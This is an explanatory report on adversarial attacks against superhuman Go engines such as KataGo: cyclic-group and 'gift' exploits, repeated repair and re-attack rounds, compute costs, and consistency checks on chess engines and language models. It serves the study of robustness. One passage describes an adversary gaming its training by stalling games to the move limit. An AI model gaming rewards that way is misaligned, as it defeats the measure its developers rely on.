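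The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had never trained against that engine. It had beaten ELF OpenGo about as often. The transformer is much weaker at 512 visits than at the settings used against professionals, but the adversary is still far too weak to have won by playing better Go. In the sample games on FAR AI's page, the adversary wins by about 80 to 130 points and loses by about 260 to 340.

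Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, using about 409 GPU-days of compute. The new version won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. It still captured loops, but it tended to build small groups inside them and to fill most of the board with stones.

One of its games shows how badly the transformer misjudged the danger. The adversary had finished its group in the centre by move 49, and the transformer completed a loop around it at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the stones inside, which should have ended the attack, but the adversary built another group in the empty space. By move 283 nothing could save the loop, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

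Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at the same setting. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have a chance only if it detected the danger early. From about move 176 he filled the loop's liberties and pressed the transformer into making the last connections that closed it. After move 208 the loop was lost, and the transformer later resigned.

So an engine can have this weakness without using convolutions. FAR AI writes on its page that the result rules them out as the root cause. Tseng and colleagues largely agree, though they allow that a far deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem. The conclusion is reasonable for what all the engines have in common, but the result is weaker evidence about KataGo itself. Convolutions might still produce the error there in the way Wu describes, while the transformer arrives at a similar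 error by another route. A transformer also has many layers in sequence, so it too could learn to add up liberties step by step.

The transformer's training was short, but longer training probably would not have taught it to judge loops. The KataGo network first attacked had at least 28 times as much training and lost to the same trick.

The test doesn't rule out Wu's simpler version of the hypothesis, because that version doesn't depend on convolutions. It is only that networks trained this way learn one wrong shortcut or another for judging groups, and that these shortcuts fail on loops. The test does weaken the idea that the networks all misjudge loops because they pass information between neighbouring points.

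The network's design may still affect how severe the error is. Tseng and colleagues cite *ResTNet* (2024), by T.-L. Wu and colleagues, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. The hybrid beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and did better on a fixed set of loop positions from the original attack, but it still got some of them wrong. An adversary trained against the hybrid could search for the loops it handles worst, so a better score on the fixed set doesn't show how hard the hybrid would be to beat.

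### Too few loops in training

With convolutions largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. An engine that only plays opponents that match its strength and evaluate positions the same way has little incentive to explore. It can learn a method of judging groups that works well in those games but fails badly on cyclic groups.

Self-play may preserve the engines' misjudgment of loops even when training includes seemingly enough examples to correct it. Dangerous loops are rare, but at Wu's upper estimate of one per thousand games, the 57 million training games of the network first attacked could have included up to 57,000 of them. Suppose that a self-play game produces a black loop that White could capture. Black doesn't defend the loop because the network rates it as safe, and White doesn't attack it because White uses the same network. The loop is still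 on the board when the game ends, so the value network is again trained to predict that loops survive. An adversary is rewarded whenever the engine is wrong, so its training favors attacking the loop.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from KataGo's own training. In December 2022, Wu began starting a small fraction of one percent of the self-play games from positions with loops. Within about two months, the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. He concluded that loops had previously been much rarer than that in the training games. The comparison is loose because he had chosen the new positions by hand and included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. A network probably learns more from such examples than from loops that arise by chance.

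The order in which the network improved also fits the explanation that self-play lacked examples of loops. In RobertJasiek's forum thread, Wu reports that the network first learned to judge positions a few moves before the capture, and he expected the knowledge to spread to earlier positions over successive networks. Self-play has to produce some captures before the network can learn which positions lead to them, and only then will the engine start to play for those positions or avoid them.

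Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Strong engines handle many positions they have never seen, because most of what they have learned about fighting carries over from one position to another, but it evidently doesn't carry over to loops. Wu points out that fights around loops also take an enormous number of forms. The loop may be large or small, it may have a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Tseng and colleagues found that retrained engines learn to judge some of these forms but still fail on others. The most plausible explanation is therefore that the engines were trained on too few examples of loops and rely on a shortcut that works almost everywhere else.

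It is also unclear whether self-play causes the blind spot. According to Tseng and colleagues, *ResTNet* learned from games played by people and by convolutional engines, and still misjudged loops. Dangerous loops are rare in those games, as they are in self-play. Perhaps any collection of good games would leave a network with the same blind spot. If so, adding more strong opponents to training wouldn't help much unless some of them tried to exploit the engine.

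Researchers could test the coverage explanation by training several networks from scratch, varying only the share of games that begin with loops. Each network would train on some kinds of loop and then be tested on others. If a shortage of examples is the main cause, errors should fall steadily as that share rises. If a network learned only the kinds it had trained on, the problem would lie more in how it generalises.

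In the forum thread, luigi passes on a suggestion to train an engine on toroidal Go, where the left edge of the board joins the right and the top joins the bottom, so groups form loops much more often. The engine could learn by ordinary self-play, with no adversary and no hand-picked starting positions. If it judged loops well, the rarity of loops in normal Go would become a much stronger explanation for the engines' mistakes. If it still made the same mistakes, the fault would have to lie in self-play itself or in how neural networks learn more generally.

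## Repairs and new attacks, December 2022 to 2026

Wu began repairing KataGo before anyone had tested an explanation of the error. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attackers disclosed the exploit in December 2022, and that KataGo's training began to include self-play games starting from positions with loops the same month. According to Tseng and colleagues, these were initially 0.08% of self-play games. The first starting positions followed the adversary's strategy. Wu added more as online players found other kinds of loop, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

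Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training. KataGo plays both sides of these games, as in ordinary self-play, so it never plays against the adversary. But people have to supply the positions, so KataGo trains only on the kinds of loop they think to include.

### The first repair and the first answer to it

By May 2023 KataGo had trained this way for five months. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that the newest network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary. The adversary won the other 118 (5.9%), whereas it had won every game against the June 2022 network that Wang and colleagues first attacked. When the new network used search, the adversary lost all 400 games.

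The attackers then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the May 2023 network. This took 168 million training steps and 1,155 V100 GPU-days, about half the compute used to train the original adversary. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000. The second figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%.

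The new attack still captured a loop. The main difference was that the loop now stood in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. A person who had learned to defend against the first attack would have had no trouble with the second, but KataGo had evidently learned something narrower than the general fact that a loop can run out of liberties.

### Three ways to measure robustness

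Tseng and colleagues tested later repairs in a 2024 paper, published by the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They measured in three ways whether an engine this strong could also be made hard to exploit.

They call an engine human-robust if a person of ordinary skill couldn't rescue it from its own blunders. The test supposes an all-knowing observer who watches the engine play and can hand some of its decisions to such a person, but can't advise the person on which moves to make. The engine fails if the person would consistently and intentionally do much better, for example by turning lost games into wins. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who happen to block an attack by capturing stones they needn't capture. They would stop making those captures, and lose the protection, once they understood the game better.

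The second measure is the cost of an attack. Let π be an engine that uses an amount of computation I for each move. Its training-compute robustness at level p is

R_p(π) is the least training compute that produces an adversary which wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against π, using no more than I per move.

At p = 0.1, for example, the adversary has to win 90% of its games. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R_p(π), and a failed attack proves little. At p = 0.5, repeating the engine's whole training always gives an upper limit, because the attacker would then win half the games against it. An attack is interesting if it takes far fewer resources than repeating that training.

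The third measure is how quickly an engine's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the engine's results improve against a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount. If the engine needs more extra search to beat a very weak adversary than to beat its copy, search is a poor remedy for the weakness the adversary exploits.

### The gift attack

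The next target was KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. It had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training data as the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best human at about 64 visits.

To encourage a new kind of attack, the researchers resumed training from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on loops. After about 1,700 more GPU-days, this adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, an attack that doesn't involve loops, and the superko rule then prevents KataGo from repairing the damage.

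An invented corner position shows how this works. White is the victim, and column a is the left edge of the board.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second line | Black | Black | White | White |
| first line | empty | White | empty | White |

Suppose the two black stones belong to a surrounded group whose only eye is elsewhere. The group is dead unless Black can make a second eye here. White doesn't need to make a move to prevent this, because if Black plays in the corner at a1, threatening the white stone on b1, White connects at c1 and Black has no second eye.

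Now suppose White plays at a1 instead of leaving the corner alone. The white stones on a1 and b1 then have one liberty left, at c1, and Black captures both by playing there. Black's new stone has a single liberty, at b1. If White captured it by playing there, the board would return to the position before White's gift, with a white stone on b1 and nothing on a1 or c1. The superko rule forbids this, so White has to play elsewhere. Unless White can make a large enough threat, Black then plays at b1 and encloses the corner point as a second eye, which brings the dead group to life.

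Go players call the exchange "sending two, returning one". The ordinary ko rule would allow White's recapture, because it forbids only a return to the position just before the opponent's last move. Even under that rule, White would gain nothing, because the exchange would restore the original position. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues therefore find the mistake strange, and do not explain how it arose.

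The gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Wu thought it more likely that the adversary had specialised in one opponent than that newer networks had acquired a new weakness. When he examined older networks, he found that they also misjudged positions from the adversary's games. The blind spot had probably existed for years before any search found it.

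During training, the adversary also learned to exploit a flaw in the training procedure by prolonging games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit. The program scored such games as they stood, so an adversary could benefit from stalling in a position that it would lose if play continued. Tseng and colleagues began to count these games as losses for the adversary, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than for any ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

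### Two more attacks with loops

The December 2023 network also remained vulnerable to loops. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days. It played against successive official KataGo networks released from August to December 2023, so it adapted as the repair progressed. It won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536.

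This adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the loop, while the original adversary's shapes had varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged fewer loops after the repair, so an adversary needed a narrow strategy to win consistently.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the loop adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits a few months before, lost all 200 at that setting. The repair worked faster than the one in 2022, which had needed several hundred million training steps to make a large difference.

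The May 2024 network held only against those attacks. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary again, this time against the May 2024 network. After just 293 GPU-days, the new adversary won 75% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its loops were oblong and larger than the original ones. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training because games against victims that search deeply had come to require too much compute.

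The table follows the order of the official networks. The GPU-day figures cover only the new training, and each later loop attack builds on an earlier one.

| KataGo network | Attack | New GPU-days | Win rate and victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | original loop | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 |
| May 2023 | loop at the side of the board | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | gift of two stones | about 1,700 | 91% at 512 |
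| December 2023 | loop with a fixed inner shape | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | larger, oblong loop | 293 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

The May 2024 network did worse than its predecessor in the last column, despite more adversarial training, apparently because it faced a better attack. The adversary with the oblong loops won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits without ever having trained against it, while the adversary that had trained against it won 27%. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had happened upon a narrow strategy that was hard to improve, and that its long sequence of opponents slowed it down.

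The win rate against a repaired engine therefore depends heavily on which attack the search finds. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped after testing the old adversaries on the May 2024 network, the 3% and 0% win rates would have made the repair look successful.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer was repairing an engine that people use every day, and he devoted only a small part of its training to loops. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort would work. They used iterated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a defender take turns improving.

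They started from the June 2022 network and the original loop adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. Once the victim's results stopped improving, they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

The victim played its games against the adversary from an empty board. Such games teach it less than games started from chosen positions, but setting them up requires no knowledge of loops. They made up 18% of the total, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training, and the rest were ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues chose this mixture after preliminary tests. Networks often became noticeably weaker when self-play supplied 80% or less of their training data, and were slow to improve against the adversary when it supplied 95% or more. The team aimed for about 90%, which meant that 82% of the games had to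 be self-play, because a self-play game yields twice as much data on good moves as a game against the adversary.

The repair made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the final victim rated about 107 Elo points below the June 2022 network and lost 66% of the games between them. It was still far stronger than any person, at roughly 5,017 on the human scale.

In each round, the victim soon beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, though the adversary was following a plan that any amateur could refute. With very little search it still lost often, because the network itself had only partly learned to counter the attack and relied on search to compensate. In the ninth round, for example, the victim won about 97% of games at 300 visits throughout its training, but at 8 visits its win rate rose only from 49%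 to 74%.

Each victim's training data included all the games from previous rounds, and each victim could beat every earlier adversary when the victim used at least 16 visits. The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as training the victim.

All nine adversaries captured loops, and what changed from round to round was mainly the stones around and inside them. The first adversary kept a small living group inside the loop and lured the victim into making an eye. The second built a very large group there. In rounds four to six, the adversary marked out territory and let the victim invade, so that the invading stones closed the loop. The seventh and eighth used ko fights inside the loop, and the ninth finally settled on a small diamond of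 stones. Pelrine, who analysed the games, judged that someone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims had to learn almost every variation separately.

The official December 2023 network shared this weakness with the nine-round victim. Without having trained against that network, the ninth adversary won 66% of its games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Wu had repaired the network with different positions and a different procedure, but both repairs evidently failed to cover some of the same loops.

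### Fresh attacks on the final victim

The ninth adversary had trained against eight earlier versions of the same victim, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries only against the finished version.

The first of these started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training as the victim. Even without any search of its own, it won 13%. It learned quickly at first, winning more than 60% of its games against 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary reached that level against the unrepaired network. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training no longer helped.

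FAR AI uses a sample game to show how the adversary works. The adversary first induces the victim to form bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. A bamboo joint normally connects the stones securely, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other. In the sample game, the victim formed joints at moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 its stones had closed into a large loop.

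The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while it surrounds this loop, then threatens to cut one of the bamboo joints. The victim protects the joint in the usual way, which fills the loop's last liberty and lets the adversary capture the whole loop on the next move. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing one of the stones in atari. Protecting the joint is almost always right in Go, and the victim's network was presumably trained on many times more positions where it works than positions where it loses.

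The second fresh adversary started from the original loop adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It opens by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could win at once on komi by passing too, but a KataGo setting that discourages passing prevented this. With that setting off, the attack fails as Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained under those conditions would have found another loop.

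Nine rounds of training had therefore made the victim harder to beat when it searches deeply. The original adversary needed 750 GPU-days of training to win 64.6% of its games against the unrepaired network at 4,096 visits. Neither fresh adversary came close to that win rate, even after 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days of total training. Only the ninth adversary succeeded at this setting, after 7,337 GPU-days.

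A new attack at 4,096 visits may still be possible. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against deep search, and training curves don't show in advance whether such a jump will come. The starting point seems to matter too, but nobody can predict how. One adversary started with the June 2022 network's own weights, which should have given it an excellent knowledge of Go, but its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million steps.

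### Which attacks a person could reproduce

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' game records and tried the attacks by hand, again without help from a program during play. All three series of games were against the December 2023 network.

Pelrine could make the gift attack work only when KataGo didn't search. He easily got it to give away stones, but found it harder to keep the score close enough for the gift to decide the game. He tried several times at 256 and 512 visits and failed. Pelrine and his co-authors think the attack is difficult because KataGo has to search the corner just enough to rate the gift as a good move, then stop before it reaches the consequence, which is only a few moves away. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, its search assumes the opponent will continue in the corner, and finds the trap. The adversary can balance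 these probabilities across the whole board more precisely than a person can, though even its results collapse above about 1,024 visits.

The loop with the fixed inner shape was the hardest to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the loop also served another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. KataGo made the same decisive mistake when he gave it 4,096 visits in that position. The adversary doesn't seem to use such double threats, so he may have won by a somewhat different method.

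Pelrine succeeded with the larger, oblong loop on his third attempt, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary had developed this attack against the May 2024 network, but Pelrine played against the older network to compare the two loop attacks. He had the most difficulty judging how big to make the group inside the loop. It had to be big, but if it became too big, KataGo could invade it or connect the loop to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that KataGo couldn't escape by capturing one of them.

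These wins show that a strong amateur with good examples to study could still beat the engine after a year of repair. They don't show how often he would win, since he was looking for only one win in each case. Tseng and colleagues report no manual wins against the May 2024 network or the victim from the nine-round experiment.

Defending is much easier. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could stop the attacks virtually every time. Against most of the loops, the defender only has to capture the few weak stones inside before the loop runs out of liberties. Against the gift attack, the defender only has to avoid offering the gift. Every repaired engine therefore fails by the researchers' first measure, even in the weakest version of the test.

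### The cost of repairs and attacks

The nine-round experiment gives the clearest comparison of the compute used for defense and attack because the same people trained both sides. Training the victim took 282 GPU-days over all nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim needed only 8 GPU-days to learn to beat the previous adversary. Training the next adversary took 1,195 GPU-days, although part of that was used training against poorly chosen opponents.

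So repairing a program against a known attack takes few resources. Wu needed only a few positions per thousand games to defeat the original adversary. But each repair stops one attack, and a new one has always followed. Tseng and colleagues say the balance favours the attacker. The defender has to cover every kind of loop, because an attacker needs only one kind that the defender has missed.

*Beyond the Board* reports that attacks on the repaired engines required more training than attacks on the original KataGo. This is clearly true of deep search in the nine-round experiment. For the official networks, it depends on whether the count includes the training that each adversary inherited. With that training included, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary.

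The latest step in that series nevertheless took the least compute. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, which had a further year of repairs. Starting without an adversary would presumably take far more, but no published experiment has measured this for the May 2024 network.

The compute needed to attack KataGo has also grown more slowly than the compute used to train it. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the June 2022 network took 21,681 GPU-days, more than the earlier estimate of at least 15,881, partly because they allow for deeper search in the later self-play games. By their estimate, the original adversary took 10% as much compute to train as its victim. The May 2024 network took 41,511 GPU-days, and the adversary that beat it took 9% as much. Judging by the known attacks, and relative to its training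 compute, KataGo was no more robust after 17 months of repairs than before them.

The third measure gives mixed results. The gift attack and the two fresh attacks on the nine-round victim quickly become less effective as the victim searches more. The strongest loop attacks weaken more slowly, and victims need more additional search to beat them than to beat copies of themselves.

### Defences not yet tried

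Tseng and colleagues think that an engine might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, but each attack takes hundreds of GPU-days to find. Searching for weaknesses without playing complete games could reduce that time. In latent adversarial training, for example, a program disturbs the numbers inside the network directly and trains the network to behave well anyway. This takes much less computation than training an adversary to bring about a bad position on the board. It is not yet known whether such disturbances would resemble what a real loop does to the network.

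Another possibility is to replace ordinary self-play with PSRO (policy-space response oracles), in which the program keeps a population of players. It repeatedly trains a new player to do as well as possible against a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the population. A player that wins only by capturing loops would be useless in ordinary self-play, but PSRO would add it to the population, and later players would have to cope with it. The training could discover and remove such weaknesses without anyone pointing them out. The difficulty is again the amount of computation, since training each new player resembles running one of the attacks described above.

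DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, aims at a Nash equilibrium more directly. Its learning rule is designed to converge instead of cycling through strategies. It has worked in Stratego, which has about 10^175 times as many possible continuations as Go. But DeepNash only approximates an equilibrium, so a Go engine trained this way would still need testing by an adversary that searches for remaining weaknesses.

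The engine could also keep learning while people play against it. All the attacks rely on the victim staying the same for hundreds of thousands of games. If it changed whenever it began losing suspiciously, the adversary would have to keep adapting. This could protect an engine that runs only on its owner's servers, where the owner sees every game. It would do less for KataGo, because anyone can download a copy, freeze it and train against it in private. The public engine would face the attack only after it was finished, and might have just a few defeats to learn from before the attacker moved on.

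### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to train and change the engine since these attacks. According to the update notes on KataGo's training site, a release in April 2025 added support for boards of up to 50×50 and began recording extra data for research on search. The first official release that can run transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. The first transformer joined the training run on 25 August, and self-play then began to switch to transformers. In mid-September the developers reported that training was fast and healthy, and that they were still fixing problems that probably made the transformers weaker than they should be.

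A transformer is now the highest-rated network on the site. Its name indicates that it was trained on about 6.5 billion rows of data, about 50% more than the May 2024 network. The rating doesn't measure how well it handles loops, because it comes from games between KataGo networks, none of which tries to build one.

The update notes for 2025 and 2026 don't mention loop attacks either. The last official network with published tests appears to be the one from May 2024, which was not quite the newest kind at the time. A larger design had come out on 2 May, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because their attack software would have needed substantial changes to run it.

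It is therefore unknown how well the current KataGo would withstand a new loop attack. The change to transformers is not by itself good evidence that it would, since FAR AI's own transformer also misjudged loops. However, that engine had not been trained on loop positions, while the official networks have trained for years on games that start from them. Training another adversary would test the current networks, and because the weights are public, this could be done without the developers' help.

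## Other ways of finding errors in stronger systems, 2022 to 2026

Training an adversary can take thousands of GPU-days, and someone must then find the mistake in the games it wins. Researchers have also searched for single positions that a program misjudges. This usually takes much less compute because nobody has to steer the program there from the start of a game. But a single position has no final score, so the researchers need another way to tell that a stronger player is wrong.

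### A position composed by hand

The board position that inspired the attack on KataGo came from Michael Dennis, a member of the team. In the version Wang and colleagues published, Black's stones stand in separate columns next to a large white group. Black moves first and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the separate black groups, Black immediately connects them. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two groups still apart. Eventually all the black stones are connected, and Black captures the white group they surround.

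When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that the plan is hard for KataGo because it takes many moves and allows no mistakes. If Black fails to answer even once, White fills both empty points between two black groups and separates them permanently. Even a small error rate could therefore lose many games. For example, if Black needed 30 correct replies in a row and got each one right 98.3% of the time, it would win only about 60% of its games, since 0.983^30 is about 0.6.

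A beginner can be sure that KataGo is wrong here, because the rule amounts to a proof that Black wins. But few positions allow such a proof. This one looks nothing like one from a real game, and a person had to think of it.

### Extra stones that should change nothing

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes an automated search for positions that mislead Go engines. Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from recorded games, including professional tournament finals and AlphaGo Zero's self-play. They added one or two stones that shouldn't affect the result, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side, then checked whether the engine's evaluation or choice of move became badly wrong.

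KataGo with 800 visits per move served as a stronger "examiner" for determining what counted as wrong. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1. An engine that judged the original position correctly failed the test if its evaluation of the altered position was off by at least 0.5, or if its chosen move reduced the chance of winning by at least that much.

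The extra stones could also mislead the examiner, so Lan and colleagues made it consider the move that had been best in the original position. KataGo could then serve as the examiner in tests of KataGo itself.

Each game produced about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the examiner to check. The program first ran the faster engine under test on them, and used the examiner only when that engine's evaluation differed enough from the examiner's evaluation of the original position. This filter removed more than 99% of the positions.

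Without search, KataGo's network chose a losing move in at least one altered position from 92% of the games. With 50 visits, KataGo did so in 13 of the 19 AlphaGo Zero games in that test. In one position, it saved four of its own stones when it could have captured a much more valuable white group. However, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo isn't yet superhuman at 50 visits.

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked a random sample of 100 positions. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They could confirm every losing move when the engine had played without search, but only 70% when it had searched, because search had removed the most obvious blunders and left subtler ones. As an engine improves, its remaining errors may therefore become both rarer and harder for people to recognise.

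The judge can be a weaker program instead of a human. Lan and colleagues also tested an engine for NoGo, a related game that forbids captures and has no human experts. Their judge was an older kind of search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the engine. It still confirmed serious errors in positions from half of the 20 games they examined.

Wang and colleagues objected that such positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes the most recent moves as input, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless move. And an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

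The move history explains some of the errors. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy output over two different orders of the recent moves, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. With up to two stones, it fell only from 100% to 89%. They acknowledge that they had no way to lead an engine into these positions. This is a convincing objection to the idea that an opponent could use the errors to win, but it matters less to someone who uses an engine for analysis, since that person chooses the positions.

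### Contradictory answers

Both methods depend on knowing the right answer, from a proof or from a stronger player. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found errors without that knowledge by looking for answers that can't all be correct. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

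They applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the evaluation, and neither should playing the only legal move. The table gives the results with 400 visits per position. If draws are ignored, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

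| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation differs by more than 0.25 | Evaluation differs by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

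Some of these contradictions would decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could checkmate.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far. It found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling, but fewer small ones.

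Results for Stockfish, another superhuman chess engine, suggest that many of its contradictions come from shallow search. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication by Martin and colleagues in which Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Every position had a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared.

A program can also be consistently wrong. A doomed loop is still doomed after the board is rotated, so KataGo might misjudge it the same way in every orientation and pass the test. Comparing KataGo's evaluations before and after its own recommended moves would be more promising, because its estimate drops sharply once its search finds the capture. But the tester would first need positions with doomed loops, and a random sample would contain very few.

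Consistency checks also work outside games, where there may be no stronger judge. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. In a different test, the older GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but changed each of those decisions when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

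Fluri and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4's contradictions by telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. The share of severe contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to pass one check may therefore do little to help it pass others, much as KataGo's repairs stopped some loop attacks but not others.

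Hu and colleagues tried similar checks on six newer language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model 500 chess positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly called the rotated position illegal.

### Why ordinary testing misses such flaws

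Suppose a tester watches an engine play 1,000 ordinary games and sees no failures. If the engine fails with probability p in each game, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for games of the kind in the sample.

A flaw that arises once in a million ordinary games would almost certainly escape such a test. Even with 10,000 games, the chance of seeing it at least once is

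1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three million games. An adversary that can steer the engine into the right kind of position may produce the same flaw in nearly every game. The engine hasn't changed, but the positions it faces have.

Endangered loops may be more common than this, but more self-play games would still reveal few failures, because neither copy of the engine attacks a loop that both rate as safe.

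Small samples can also miss the errors found in chess. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after about 0.01% of forced moves, so a tester who tried only 1,000 positions with forced moves would have about a 90% chance of finding no error that large.

### Provoking, recognising and predicting errors

An attacker can exploit an error by provoking it, but anyone who wants to repair it also has to recognise it and predict where else it will occur. Go made some of these tasks much easier than others.

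The attackers could provoke the errors mainly because they had a frozen copy of KataGo and could play as many games against it as their computers allowed. The adversary also had at most 362 options each turn, including a pass, while someone writing to a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000 choices for every word. Tseng and colleagues point out that so few legal moves should help the defender too, which is one reason they expected a Go engine to be comparatively easy to make robust.

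People could easily tell from the final score that KataGo had made a mistake somewhere, though an expert still had to find the decisive move. The score was only useful for this when people agreed on how to score the game, and they didn't agree for the pass attack. In tasks without a score, researchers had to rely on an examiner that might share the engine's blind spot, or on contradictions, which reveal an error without showing which answer is wrong.

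Predicting where the errors would recur was much harder. The loop attack had a big advantage because it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or arrangement of stones, as Wang and colleagues note when comparing it with other known weaknesses of Go engines. A person can describe the danger in a sentence and expect other engines to miss it, as several did.

But that description did not predict which loops would still cause KataGo to make errors after a repair, or that the gift attack would work against it. So a human description of an error is not enough to predict where a network will repeat it.

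Theory can sometimes predict an error before anyone has seen it. *Impartial Games* (2022) studied Nim, in which two players take objects from shared piles. Finding the winning move requires working out whether certain totals are odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. The paper predicted that programs like AlphaZero would struggle with Nim on large boards, and its experiments confirmed this. Mathematicians have a complete formula for Nim, so even a weak player can check every move, but nobody can write down what a network would have to compute to play Go perfectly.

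### Searches in other games

Other games can show which of these conditions matter. A frozen opponent and a clear score also helped researchers attack a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained small networks to exploit fixed versions of the program. The networks' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against more advanced versions, so further training had made the program harder for these particular attackers to exploit. As in Go, this result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

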